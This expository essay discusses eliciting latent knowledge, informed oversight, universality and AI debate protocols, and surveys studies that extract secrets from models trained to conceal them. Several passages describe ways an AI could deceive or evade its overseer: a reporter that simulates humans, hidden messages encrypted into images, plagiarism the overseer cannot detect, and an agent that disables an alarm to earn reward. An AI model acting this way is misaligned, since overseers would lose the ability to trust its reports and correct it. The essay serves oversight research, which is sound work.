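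AI systems could help people with both by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. People would then understand more, and the operator could use tricks that a simulation of a person without that help would miss.

They object that this may take too much effort. The predictor acquired its knowledge by *gradient descent*, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to their weights, each of which reduces the error a little. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas science improves human knowledge through steps that people understand. There is no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge for the same effort.

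Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would cost significantly more to train. A biologist with only the first would have accurate predictions and would lack mainly the computation needed to turn them into an explanation.

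### What makes a cost prohibitive

This objection depends on a limit on computation, which Christiano and colleagues call competitiveness. They compare any solution with an *unaligned benchmark*, the model a developer would get by training for performance alone. A model with an honest reporter must perform about as well as the benchmark, run in about the same time and take only a little more computation to train. Ideally, the extra training computation should grow more slowly than the computation used to train the benchmark.

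The limit exists because systems that choose incomprehensible plans may be very effective. Someone would then have a strong incentive to build them, and a much more expensive honest system might not be able to compete.

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor costs $100 million to train and competitors' prices leave room to spend another 10 per cent on oversight. Suppose also that assisted science could teach people everything the predictor has learned for $5 billion. That is 500 times the $10 million available, so a company in a competitive market could not fund it, even if a government could. Competitiveness thus ties the overseer's budget to the cost of the model she oversees. Training a larger model raises her budget but may also give her more to rederive.

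Nobody has shown that gradient descent has this advantage over science. Christiano and colleagues say only that the advantage looks plausible, and they would accept an argument that groups of people doing science could learn whatever gradient descent learns.

### Borrowing the model's picture of the world

If gradient descent finds knowledge more cheaply, people could use it to search for things they ought to believe. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal for doing so, in three steps:

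1. Define a space of possible changes to people's picture of the world.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting any given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts of the data, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.

For example, suppose the vault's camera sometimes freezes. One candidate change is the belief that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can alter the row beside it. The search would favour this belief if people who held it would predict the freezes better. They could then use it to recognise an attack on the camera's memory. The search would provide the computation they lacked to discover the effect themselves.

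In this example, the new belief leaves people's ideas of diamonds and robbers intact. But the search selects for good forecasts of the video, and the network that makes the best forecasts may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. Or it may keep the familiar names but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopted the new network could predict every pixel and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch*, where an *ontology* is a set of basic concepts for describing the world.

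A model might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social change using principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry more about mismatches between the model's concepts and people's that are too messy to describe briefly. They point out that researchers can already recognise some of the computation inside large language models but cannot recognise much of the rest.

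At this point people lack a translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe hand us the code and enough computing power to run it. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, and the correspondence might be obvious once we had found it. If so, the missing translation is a computational gap, because people would be searching for something they could recognise.

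They want to go beyond that hope and describe how people with unlimited time to think would recognise the right translation of any network they might receive, even if nobody could ever do this in practice. They do not have such a description, and they admit that they cannot say precisely what a translation should do, or even why one should always exist. Until someone can, the overseer also lacks a definition of what she is supposed to compute, and neither more evidence nor more computation would supply one by itself.

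A translation can also be incomplete. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an essay on Christiano's earlier work, gives the example of a model that infers that exotic nanobots are making Alice cough. If people have no concept of nanobots, the model may report only what they would have said, that Alice is sick. A better report would add that people have no word for the cause and that it will confuse the usual diagnosis. According to the essay, Christiano argues that such losses may be tolerable if people can still find out about the consequences that affect them.

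### Making dishonesty expensive

Better training answers do not rule out the human simulator, so Christiano and colleagues also try penalising it for how it works. One idea is to penalise computation, because the human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out.

But simulating a person takes about the same amount of computation as the predictor grows, while translation may take more. Suppose the simulation takes 10¹² steps, and the translator has to look at a tenth of the predictor's variables, with one step for each. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, both take the same number of steps. If it has more, the translator takes more steps than the simulation, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

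Training on scenes that require harder reasoning might restore the translator's advantage. The scenes would have to contain problems that the predictor solves but that would take a simulated person a lot of computation. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it any more than a simulated person could, and the translator would have no answer to look up. Christiano and colleagues think this is the most hopeful of the failed approaches they had considered up to that point, because they cannot rule out that a clever choice of scenes would work.

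Another idea is to compare a reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenes, where people can see the tampering in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, the inconsistency reveals that it is dishonest. However, a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, so the method depends on whether doing so takes more computation than answering honestly. Christiano put the chance that some method works in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

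### The argument from access to the weights

The owners of the SmartVault hold a complete copy of the predictor, so it may seem that they cannot lack any information it has. The argument goes as follows:

1. The weights, the inputs and any random numbers the predictor uses together fix all of its internal values and outputs.
2. The overseer has the weights, a full record of the inputs and the seed that generated the random numbers.
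3. She could therefore recompute every internal value, so the conditional entropy of those values, given her evidence, is zero.
4. Whatever the predictor knows is encoded in those values, or in the values it would produce on other inputs, which she can also compute.
5. So what separates her from the predictor's knowledge is computation alone.

The first two premises hold for a careful developer, but the second fails for an outside evaluator who can only send prompts, and for anyone who has not kept a copy of everything the model read during its task. Reproducing a run exactly may also require a record of how the hardware ordered and rounded its arithmetic.

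Given those premises, the third follows. Unlike recovering the factors of an RSA key, the recomputation takes little work, about as much as running the predictor once more. The overseer can easily have every number that the predictor computed, and most of the work is in finding out what those numbers mean.

The data-processing inequality supports the argument up to a point. The predictor computes its internal values from things the overseer also has, so it has no information about the diamond, in Shannon's sense, that her evidence lacks. This is true even of what it learned in training, because whatever it retains is in the weights, which she also has.

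The fourth premise is less secure, because "knows" combines a claim about the predictor with a claim about the world. Suppose one of the predictor's internal values is 1 whenever sensors 3 and 7 disagree. In one building, sensor 7 sits inside the camera's casing, and the two disagree when someone opens it. In another, sensor 7 sits beside a radiator, and they disagree when the heating comes on. The same weights could receive the same readings in both buildings and produce a 1 in each. An overseer who has only the weights and the readings can prove that the value is 1, but she can't tell whether somebody opened the camera. For that she needs a wiring plan, or a few cases where she knows independently what happened.

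Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but one informal sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that is robustly correlated with a fact in the world, where the model performs well because of that correlation. The weights determine the feature, but the correlation also depends on the world.

The predictor may also be uncertain. Suppose its inputs and weights, used as well as possible, support a 90 per cent chance that somebody tampered with the camera. The predictor and anyone else with the same evidence would then still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, however long they computed. An honest reporter could pass on the 90 per cent, but someone would still have to open the vault to be certain. An overseer with access to the weights therefore has a computational gap about what the predictor computes, and may also have an informational gap about the diamond.

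### Knowledge that nobody can check

In 2020, Christiano sorted a model's knowledge differently, by whether training could make the model report it reliably. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes *inaccessible information* as anything a model knows that an outsider cannot reliably learn. People might learn a fact by checking the model's claim directly or by generalising from claims they can check. For instance, people who trust a model's short-term weather forecasts might extrapolate from them to test a model that forecasts hurricanes much further ahead.

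This distinction cuts across the one between evidence and computation, as the following examples show.

| What the overseer lacks | Accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The factors of a 617-digit number, which she can multiply | That a large program has no hidden trigger |
| Evidence | What the camera will show tomorrow, which she can wait to see | Whether Alice refused ice cream because she was depressed |

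The entries can change. For example, a model that learned to find triggers in small programs, where people can test every input, might turn out to be reliable on large ones. The fact that a large program has no triggers would then become accessible by generalisation, although nobody could check it directly.

When people can't check a model's explanations, training may reward the ones they find most convincing. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream today because he refuses it every third day. But today is also cold, and "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days" sounds more plausible. A model can work out what will convince people using abilities it already has, but it needs additional machinery to put its actual reasons into words. Building that machinery probably takes extra training, so the competitive pressure that limits Christiano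 and colleagues' solutions applies here too.

### Measuring what models leave unsaid

Researchers have begun to measure knowledge that language models hold but do not state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. For each question, the study sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

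Gekhman and colleagues scored a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often a scoring rule ranked the correct answer higher. External rules used only the probabilities the model assigns to its words, including the probability that it would call an answer true when asked. The internal rule was a linear probe, trained on other questions, that read the model's internal representation of the question and answer.

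One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which misled one of the models. Two correct and four wrong candidate answers made eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The correct answer "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of the 1,000 samples.

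On average across all models and question types, the probe scored 40 per cent higher than the best external rule. The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues give the share of these questions as 9 per cent in their introduction and 7.2 per cent in their detailed results.

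An overseer with the weights has everything that determines the probe's score, so she is missing computation, though repeated sampling is evidently the wrong kind. She also needs outside evidence, because the researchers trained the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on questions whose answers they had. The probe can only score answers that someone proposes. Picking the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, while adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0 per cent. To find an unknown person's spouse this way, the overseer might have to score more than eight billion names, and some wrong names would probably score higher than the right one.

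In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One gave hints about a secret word, another gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender, and the third followed instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess each secret.

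The Base64 setting has a purely computational gap, because the encoded text determines the instruction and anyone with the right program can decode it. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode it. In the other two settings, an auditor that sees only a refusal has an informational gap, because the refusal does not depend on the word or the gender. The auditor can get more evidence by asking in a different way.

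The most effective way to elicit the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a similar technique revealed the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90 per cent of the time. They mostly failed to reveal the secret word, although adding a request for the word in another language notably improved the results.

Reading the models' internal values also helped the auditor, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret internally, so the secret is often absent from the values in that run. An overseer may therefore recompute every value in one run correctly and still not find the secret, because it appears only when she runs the model on a different input.

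Secrets that researchers plant in models may differ from those that models acquire in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers would include. Over ten replies to each question, the smaller of the study's two main models stated 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it stated 73 per cent. The new training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model's existing weights.

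A user who reads one censored reply lacks evidence about the model's latent knowledge, and can get some of it through further queries. The developer already has the weights and lacks only the right computation, but nobody knows in advance which computation that is. Casademunt and colleagues found that asking the model to write the user's next message made its answers less honest, although the same technique had worked very well on two of the planted secrets. None of the techniques they tested removed every falsehood.

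When a technique recovers nothing, the overseer still cannot tell whether the model is hiding a fact or never had it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a test from criminal investigation that looks for a suspect's reaction to a detail only someone involved would recognise. The adapted test can separate hidden knowledge from absent knowledge, but it requires access to the model's internal values and works only if nobody has trained the model to evade it. *Seamless Deception* (2026) concludes that auditors cannot reliably find concealed knowledge through queries alone, and calls for them to receive the weights.

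Gekhman, Cywiński, Casademunt and their colleagues could grade their results because they already had the right answers, from a database, their own training data or an uncensored model. On questions like these, the direct translator and the human simulator would give the same answers. The SmartVault is a harder test because the people who train the reporter do not know whether the diamond is there. Researchers could approximate it by hiding the right answers from everyone who builds or trains the reporter until it has replied.

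## Why an overseer with more computing power can know less

The SmartVault's owners miss things because they understand less than the predictor, but an overseer can also miss what a weaker agent knows. Christiano uses *informed oversight* to mean working out everything an agent knows about how good its proposed action is. An overseer needs to do this if she trains the agent by rewarding its actions. If the agent knows of a flaw that she can't see, she will reward the flawed action as much as a sound one.

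*Informed oversight*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A proposes an action y and receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the action's real value, U(y). This works if A cannot predict any error in B's estimates, because A then gains nothing by aiming at the reward instead of the value. It can fail even though B is smarter, because A, while choosing y, may think of things that B does not.

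### A copied story

In Christiano's example, an overseer wants original work from an agent that may plagiarise. An agent that copied something knows its source, while a smarter overseer may have to search everything ever written to find it.

Suppose the agent picks one of ten million published stories and submits a disguised copy, with new characters and a new setting. It needs to read only one story. The overseer has a thousand times as much computation, enough to compare the submission carefully with a thousand stories. If she has to choose those stories at random, her chance of finding the source is one in ten thousand.

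Arbital gives a purer case that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The overseer wants outputs of the function that come from inputs beginning with 111. The agent tosses a coin 125 times, writes the results after 111 and applies the function once. If the overseer sees only the output, she has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs to try, so being a billion times faster than the agent hardly helps her.

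Christiano's explanation covers both cases. An agent that starts out less informed can come across an argument its overseer never considers, because even a much stronger reasoner cannot consider every argument.

### Whether the agent's history counts as evidence

An overseer who has only the submitted story faces an informational gap, because the story doesn't show what else has been published. If she also has the ten million published stories, the gap is mostly computational. A close match would identify the likely source, though two authors occasionally write similar things by coincidence. Plagiarism depends on how the agent produced the story, so only a record of its work could settle the question completely.

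How much a record helps the overseer depends on its form. If the agent looked up the story during the task, she can check what it read. If the agent memorised the story in training, its weights contain the story in a form she may not be able to read, and Christiano expects that she would need new techniques.

| What the overseer has | Does it settle whether the agent copied? | What she still has to do |
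|---|---|---|
| The submitted story | No | Obtain other stories or a record of the agent's work |
| That and all published stories | Nearly | Up to ten million comparisons |
| The story and a log of what the agent looked up | Yes, if it copied during the task | One comparison |
| The story, the weights and full training records | Yes, in principle | Interpret the agent's internal computation |

The one-way function example involves missing computation from the start, because the output already determines whether a suitable input exists. The agent's history supplies such an input, which the agent can hand over as proof to earn its reward.

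Arbital also describes an overseer who wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If the agent encrypts a message with a one-time pad and replaces random noise in the picture with the result, the picture looks exactly like an ordinary one. An overseer without the pad or the agent's history therefore lacks the information to detect the message. If the agent used a short key instead, the message would leave traces that she could find with enough computation.

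A comment on Arbital's entry points out that there is no short proof that a picture is free of hidden messages, just as there is none that a program has no hidden trigger. If a picture does contain a message, the key is a short proof of it. But the key is evidence against the agent's own work, so the overseer needs a way to elicit it. Debate, which rewards a second AI system for exposing flaws, is one attempt to do this.

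Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes offsetting a small chance of detection with a large penalty. If a copied story earns 10 points and an original one 6, the agent gains 4 points by copying. With a one in ten thousand chance of detection, a penalty above 40,000 points would make copying score lower on average than writing an original story.

The proposal assumes that the agent understands the penalty, because an agent that learns only by trial and error could copy a thousand stories and still have a 90 per cent chance of never having received it. Saunders also assumes that the overseer can specify a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the deception. Here the hints are the published stories on her list. If the source is missing from that list, she cannot detect the copying, and no penalty can compensate. The method therefore addresses missing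 computation, but only when the overseer has access to the relevant evidence.

### The lobbyist and the spy

Christiano described the problem as part of his work on *iterated amplification*, a proposal for keeping overseers ahead of the systems they train. A person trains a weak AI, then uses several copies of it as assistants in training a more capable one, and repeats the process. At each stage, the person and the assistants should together be more capable than the agent they are training. This is practical if they judge only a fraction of the agent's actions.

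In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a harmful goal but look good to the overseer, and gives each one an innocent explanation. The commenter suggested lobbying and spy films as real-life analogues, but was unsure what would happen if the overseer were more powerful than the agent.

Another commenter objected that lobbyists and spies have an advantage in information as well as computation. A politician doesn't know many of the details a lobbyist knows and has less time to think about the issue. A counterintelligence officer hasn't seen much of what the spy has seen and must divide attention among many suspects. In iterated amplification, by contrast, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The first commenter accepted that the analogy was imperfect, but still saw no positive argument that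 the outcome would be good.

The objection is right about what the overseer sees during a task. But one participant in the discussion suggested that the agent may still have an advantage from its training. Its weights retain something from every past example, while the overseer judges each new action with fixed knowledge. Giving her the training data might remove that advantage.

Christiano replied that access to the data makes informed oversight look less hopeless but does not guarantee it. Gradient descent has adjusted the agent's weights to exploit patterns in the data, and the overseer's own methods may not find the same patterns. As with the source code in the earlier example, an overseer given the data therefore has the evidence but not enough computation to use it.

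Christiano argues that an overseer who approves only actions she understands would fall behind less strict competitors, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. She could instead approve actions because similar ones have worked before, but this again allows mistakes. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and she rewards it whenever she finds no sign of an attack. If the agent disables her alarm, she sees no attacks and rewards it. The action appears to her to have an excellent record, but the agent may know why that record is misleading.

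### Better informed than any simpler computation

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define an overseer that would have no such blind spots. He calls a question-answering system, A, *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation, C. No fixed system could be better informed than every computation, so the definition lets A grow with the complexity of C. Ideally, A would need only slightly more computing power than C.

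The definition has to establish what A and C each believe. A's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. C may not answer questions, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 but would have output 0 if the number were composite, we can say that it believes 113,327 is prime. If a program plays chess as though it were trying to win, its moves may imply a belief about how many tempi (turns gained) a pawn is worth.

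It would be too much to require A to be more accurate than C about everything, since C may sometimes guess correctly by luck. Christiano instead asks how a third party, whom we can call the judge, would regard the two. Write 𝔼 for the judge's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then A *dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

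𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The judge always adopts A's estimate, whatever else the judge learns about what A and C believe. Suppose A puts the chance that a bridge will fail at 30 per cent and C puts it at 80. A judge who hears both figures must still say 30. A judge who went even to 35 because of C's figure would be treating C as having noticed something that A missed.

The definition is meant to protect against deception. If C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor, and the judge has reason to expect the backdoor to work, A should know about it. C could still trick A by making an assumption that looks foolish but turns out to be true, though the judge would have no reason to expect that. Christiano thinks this is good enough because it removes the argument for expecting harm, even though harm remains possible.

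### Which computations are hard to match

In Christiano's main examples, we search for a program f that predicts known answers, then use f on new questions. He considers whether an overseer with the training data could learn everything that f's success gives us reason to believe.

The easiest case is deduction. Suppose f reasons from the rule that Bob's eyes have a 60 per cent chance of twitching when he lies and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The overseer initially gives this rule a probability of one in a thousand. If his eyes twitched during 18 of the 30 known lies in the data, Bayes' theorem raises that probability to about 99 per cent. She can then follow f's deductions herself.

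Modelling is harder because f may not use the overseer's concepts. If f simulates every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob, the overseer also needs a *bridging hypothesis* that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding this hypothesis takes little more work than finding the simulation, but this is the same problem as the ontology mismatch in the SmartVault.

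He finds unfamiliar kinds of reasoning more worrying. One of his examples fills in a grid of numbers, each of which stands for the chance that two propositions are both true. Among the grids that fit the known facts, it picks the one with the largest determinant, a quantity computed from all the entries. With one known fact and one unknown proposition of probability a, the grid is

| | Unknown proposition | Known fact |
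|---|---|---|
| **Unknown proposition** | a | a |
| **Known fact** | a | 1 |

and its determinant is a − a², which is largest when a is ½. So the procedure gives the unknown proposition even odds. An overseer can check that arithmetic without seeing why large determinants should lead to good forecasts about, say, the stock market. If they do, she needs to learn from their success how to interpret the other entries in a much larger grid and whether to trust them.

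A computation f can also design a new reasoning procedure g without testing it much. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this case because an overseer who knows what f knows also knows why f expects g to work. He is much more worried about opaque methods whose only support is a good track record.

An overseer does not have to reconstruct everything a model does. Christiano remarks that a linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted inputs, probably contains no knowledge that we lack. For instance, a regression might add $3,000 to the predicted price of a house for each square metre, and the overseer already thinks in those terms. The computer saves her the work of choosing the weights by hand, but this need not leave her without information she needs.

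A lookup table raises a different problem. Suppose a harmful AI system works out its replies to a million questions, stores them in a table and then deletes itself. The table only retrieves replies, so an overseer can easily know everything that the table's operation gives us reason to believe. But the plan behind the replies came from the process that built the table, which may be much harder for the overseer to match. Christiano says the overseer should be concerned with that process. If she examines only the finished table, she again leaves its history out of her evidence.

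### What the definition leaves open

Christiano describes *Towards formalizing universality* as preliminary. The largest gap is that he has no formal rule for which ascriptions of belief count as "reasonable". Informally, an ascription doesn't count if the person making it did the hard computation themselves. For example, someone who factors a large number and then attributes the factors to a pocket calculator has learned nothing about the calculator. Christiano is also unsure whether anyone can give a precise meaning to what a program would have output if a prime number had been composite.

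Commenters on the essay questioned whether such beliefs exist. One asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that it doesn't matter, because attributing arbitrary beliefs to a program doesn't make it harder to surpass, and only work that makes its beliefs accurate can. Another commenter argued that an imperfectly rational agent's outputs do not determine its beliefs, so an interpreter must supply them. This is still a serious objection to Christiano's definition, which considers many interpretations but does not yet say where to stop.

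The judge's role causes more trouble, because an overseer A may be universal from one person's perspective but not from another's. A must know everything the judge knows, so if the judge has just thought of a random number, A fails the test however well it reasons. A commenter proposed a weaker condition, under which the judge, after hearing A's estimate, must have no reason to change their mind on learning more about what A and C believe.

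A reply gave a counterexample, illustrated here with numbers. Let Z₀ be 10 and Z₁ be 20. A and C both know these values, but the judge does not. Only the judge knows that the quantity X is Z₁. A thinks X is equally likely to be Z₀ or Z₁, so it gives 15 as its estimate. If the judge then learns that C believes Z₁ is 20, the judge changes the estimate to 20, so A fails the weaker test too, even though it knew the value of Z₁ as well as C did. Christiano wanted to compare the inferences that agents draw from the same data, but A fails here because it lacks one bit that the judge has, and no amount of computation would supply it.

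## Debate and interactive proofs when both sides share the evidence

An overseer who has all the evidence but too little computation needs someone else to do the work in a form she can check. The simplest case is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Each line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check the proof. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, a Lean proof contains every step, but nobody has to read them all.

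On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation on average. Many manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which by late November covered about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

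OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was worried about the results without Lean proofs. He told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

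The reader of a Lean proof still has to confirm that the formal statement at the top means what the manuscript claims, though the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that a Lean check does not establish that a result is new or important. Whether it is new depends on what other people have published, which the proof doesn't contain.

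Formal proofs also require someone to write out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. This is becoming easier: OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of results for which a model formalised all ten arguments itself. But nobody can write a contract or a review of medical evidence entirely in Lean, because some of the steps depend on human judgment. A person would have to check those steps, and there may be thousands of them, so debate is a way to have her check only one.

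### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game, in *AI safety via debate*. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers say has to be tested for each setting.

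In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of comparing every destination on every point.

To find out how much such a judge could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time procedure, H. Alone, H can decide only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may show it a witness, H can decide every question whose "yes" answers have an efficiently checkable witness. If the debaters may make a polynomial number of alternating statements, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

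The proof starts from a standard theorem. Every question in PSPACE is equivalent to a statement of the form

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(question, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts,

with a polynomial number of x's. In the debate, Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses those after "for every". If the statement is true, Alice always has a choice that keeps the rest of it true whatever Bob does next, so H accepts at the end. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false. When both play perfectly, the side with the right answer wins, and the judge has run H only once.

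Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. In a smaller version of their example, Alice claims there are 19 primes below 64, but there are actually 18. In each round, she divides the disputed range in half and says how many primes each half contains, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
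|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 49 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 is 7 × 7 and rules for Bob. The judge has done six additions and checked one number, without counting any primes herself. If Alice had told the truth, every count she gave would have been right, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim about a single number.

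Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate over the number of primes with up to 300 binary digits would take 300 rounds, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2¹⁵⁰ steps. The judge doesn't have to do that work, but Alice and Bob do, because each has to know the true counts. The theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only, and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

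### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols are meant for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying experts to read every draft would be too expensive.

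In older interactive proofs, a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, but this does not hold in general when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have two debaters compete.

They describe a task as a set of instructions with T steps, some of which query the oracle. As before, the oracle can be human judgment, search results or sensor readings, and Alice, Bob and the judge all query the same one. During training, the debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks actual people. Human time is therefore needed only for the judge's queries.

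If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes a transcript of every step and its result.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads those entries and repeats that single step, with at most one query to the oracle. If Alice's entry is right, Alice wins.

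If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step in her transcript does not follow from the entries it depends on, since a transcript without such a step would be correct. Bob can find a faulty step by carrying out the instructions himself, and he needs only 30 bits to tell the judge which of a billion steps to check. If her transcript is correct, there is no faulty step for him to find.

### When people disagree

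People often disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The main protocol therefore treats each answer from the oracle as a random draw, and Alice has to state probabilities. For each binary digit of the transcript, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the digit is 1, given the earlier entries on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and subtract 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
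3. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it.
4. If he stops it, the judge queries the oracle many times about this digit alone. Alice loses if her stated probability differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the final digit decides the outcome. Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the debaters choose the numbers 0.62 and 0.55. These add up to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the digit is 1. As long as one debater chooses at random, the result is random too, and the other debater cannot influence it.

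Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to combine all the studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and says a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob stops the debate there, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed.

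Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up over a long transcript, so the proof needs a *Lipschitz condition*. A set of instructions is K-Lipschitz if changing every oracle probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times δ. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if a plan passes 1,000 separate checks, and the plan has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing them all is only 37 per cent. Raising each probability by 0.1 percentage points makes the plan certain to pass, so K is at least 630. But if the answer is the majority view of 1,000 raters who each say "yes" with a probability of 70 per cent, K is only about 4, because reversing the majority takes a large change in the raters' views.

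The table gives the costs in terms of how they grow, where l is the length of a query.

| | Same answer every time | Answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each honest debater | T log T | K² T log T |
| Work for the judge | l log T | K² + l log T |
| The judge's queries to the oracle | A fixed number | K² |
| How often the honest side wins | Always | At least 60 per cent |

The judge can raise the 60 per cent as close to 100 as she likes by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The savings disappear if K grows as fast as the square root of T. In the example with 1,000 checks, the judge would do better to make all of them herself.

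The number of queries doesn't depend on the transcript's length, but it can still be large. When K is 1, the published protocol tests Alice's probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples. Few overseers could collect that many human judgments for one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose their constants to make the proof work, and used different ones when they formalised the theorem in Lean. About a hundred raters would be enough to test a probability to within ten percentage points, but the theorem would then guarantee much less.

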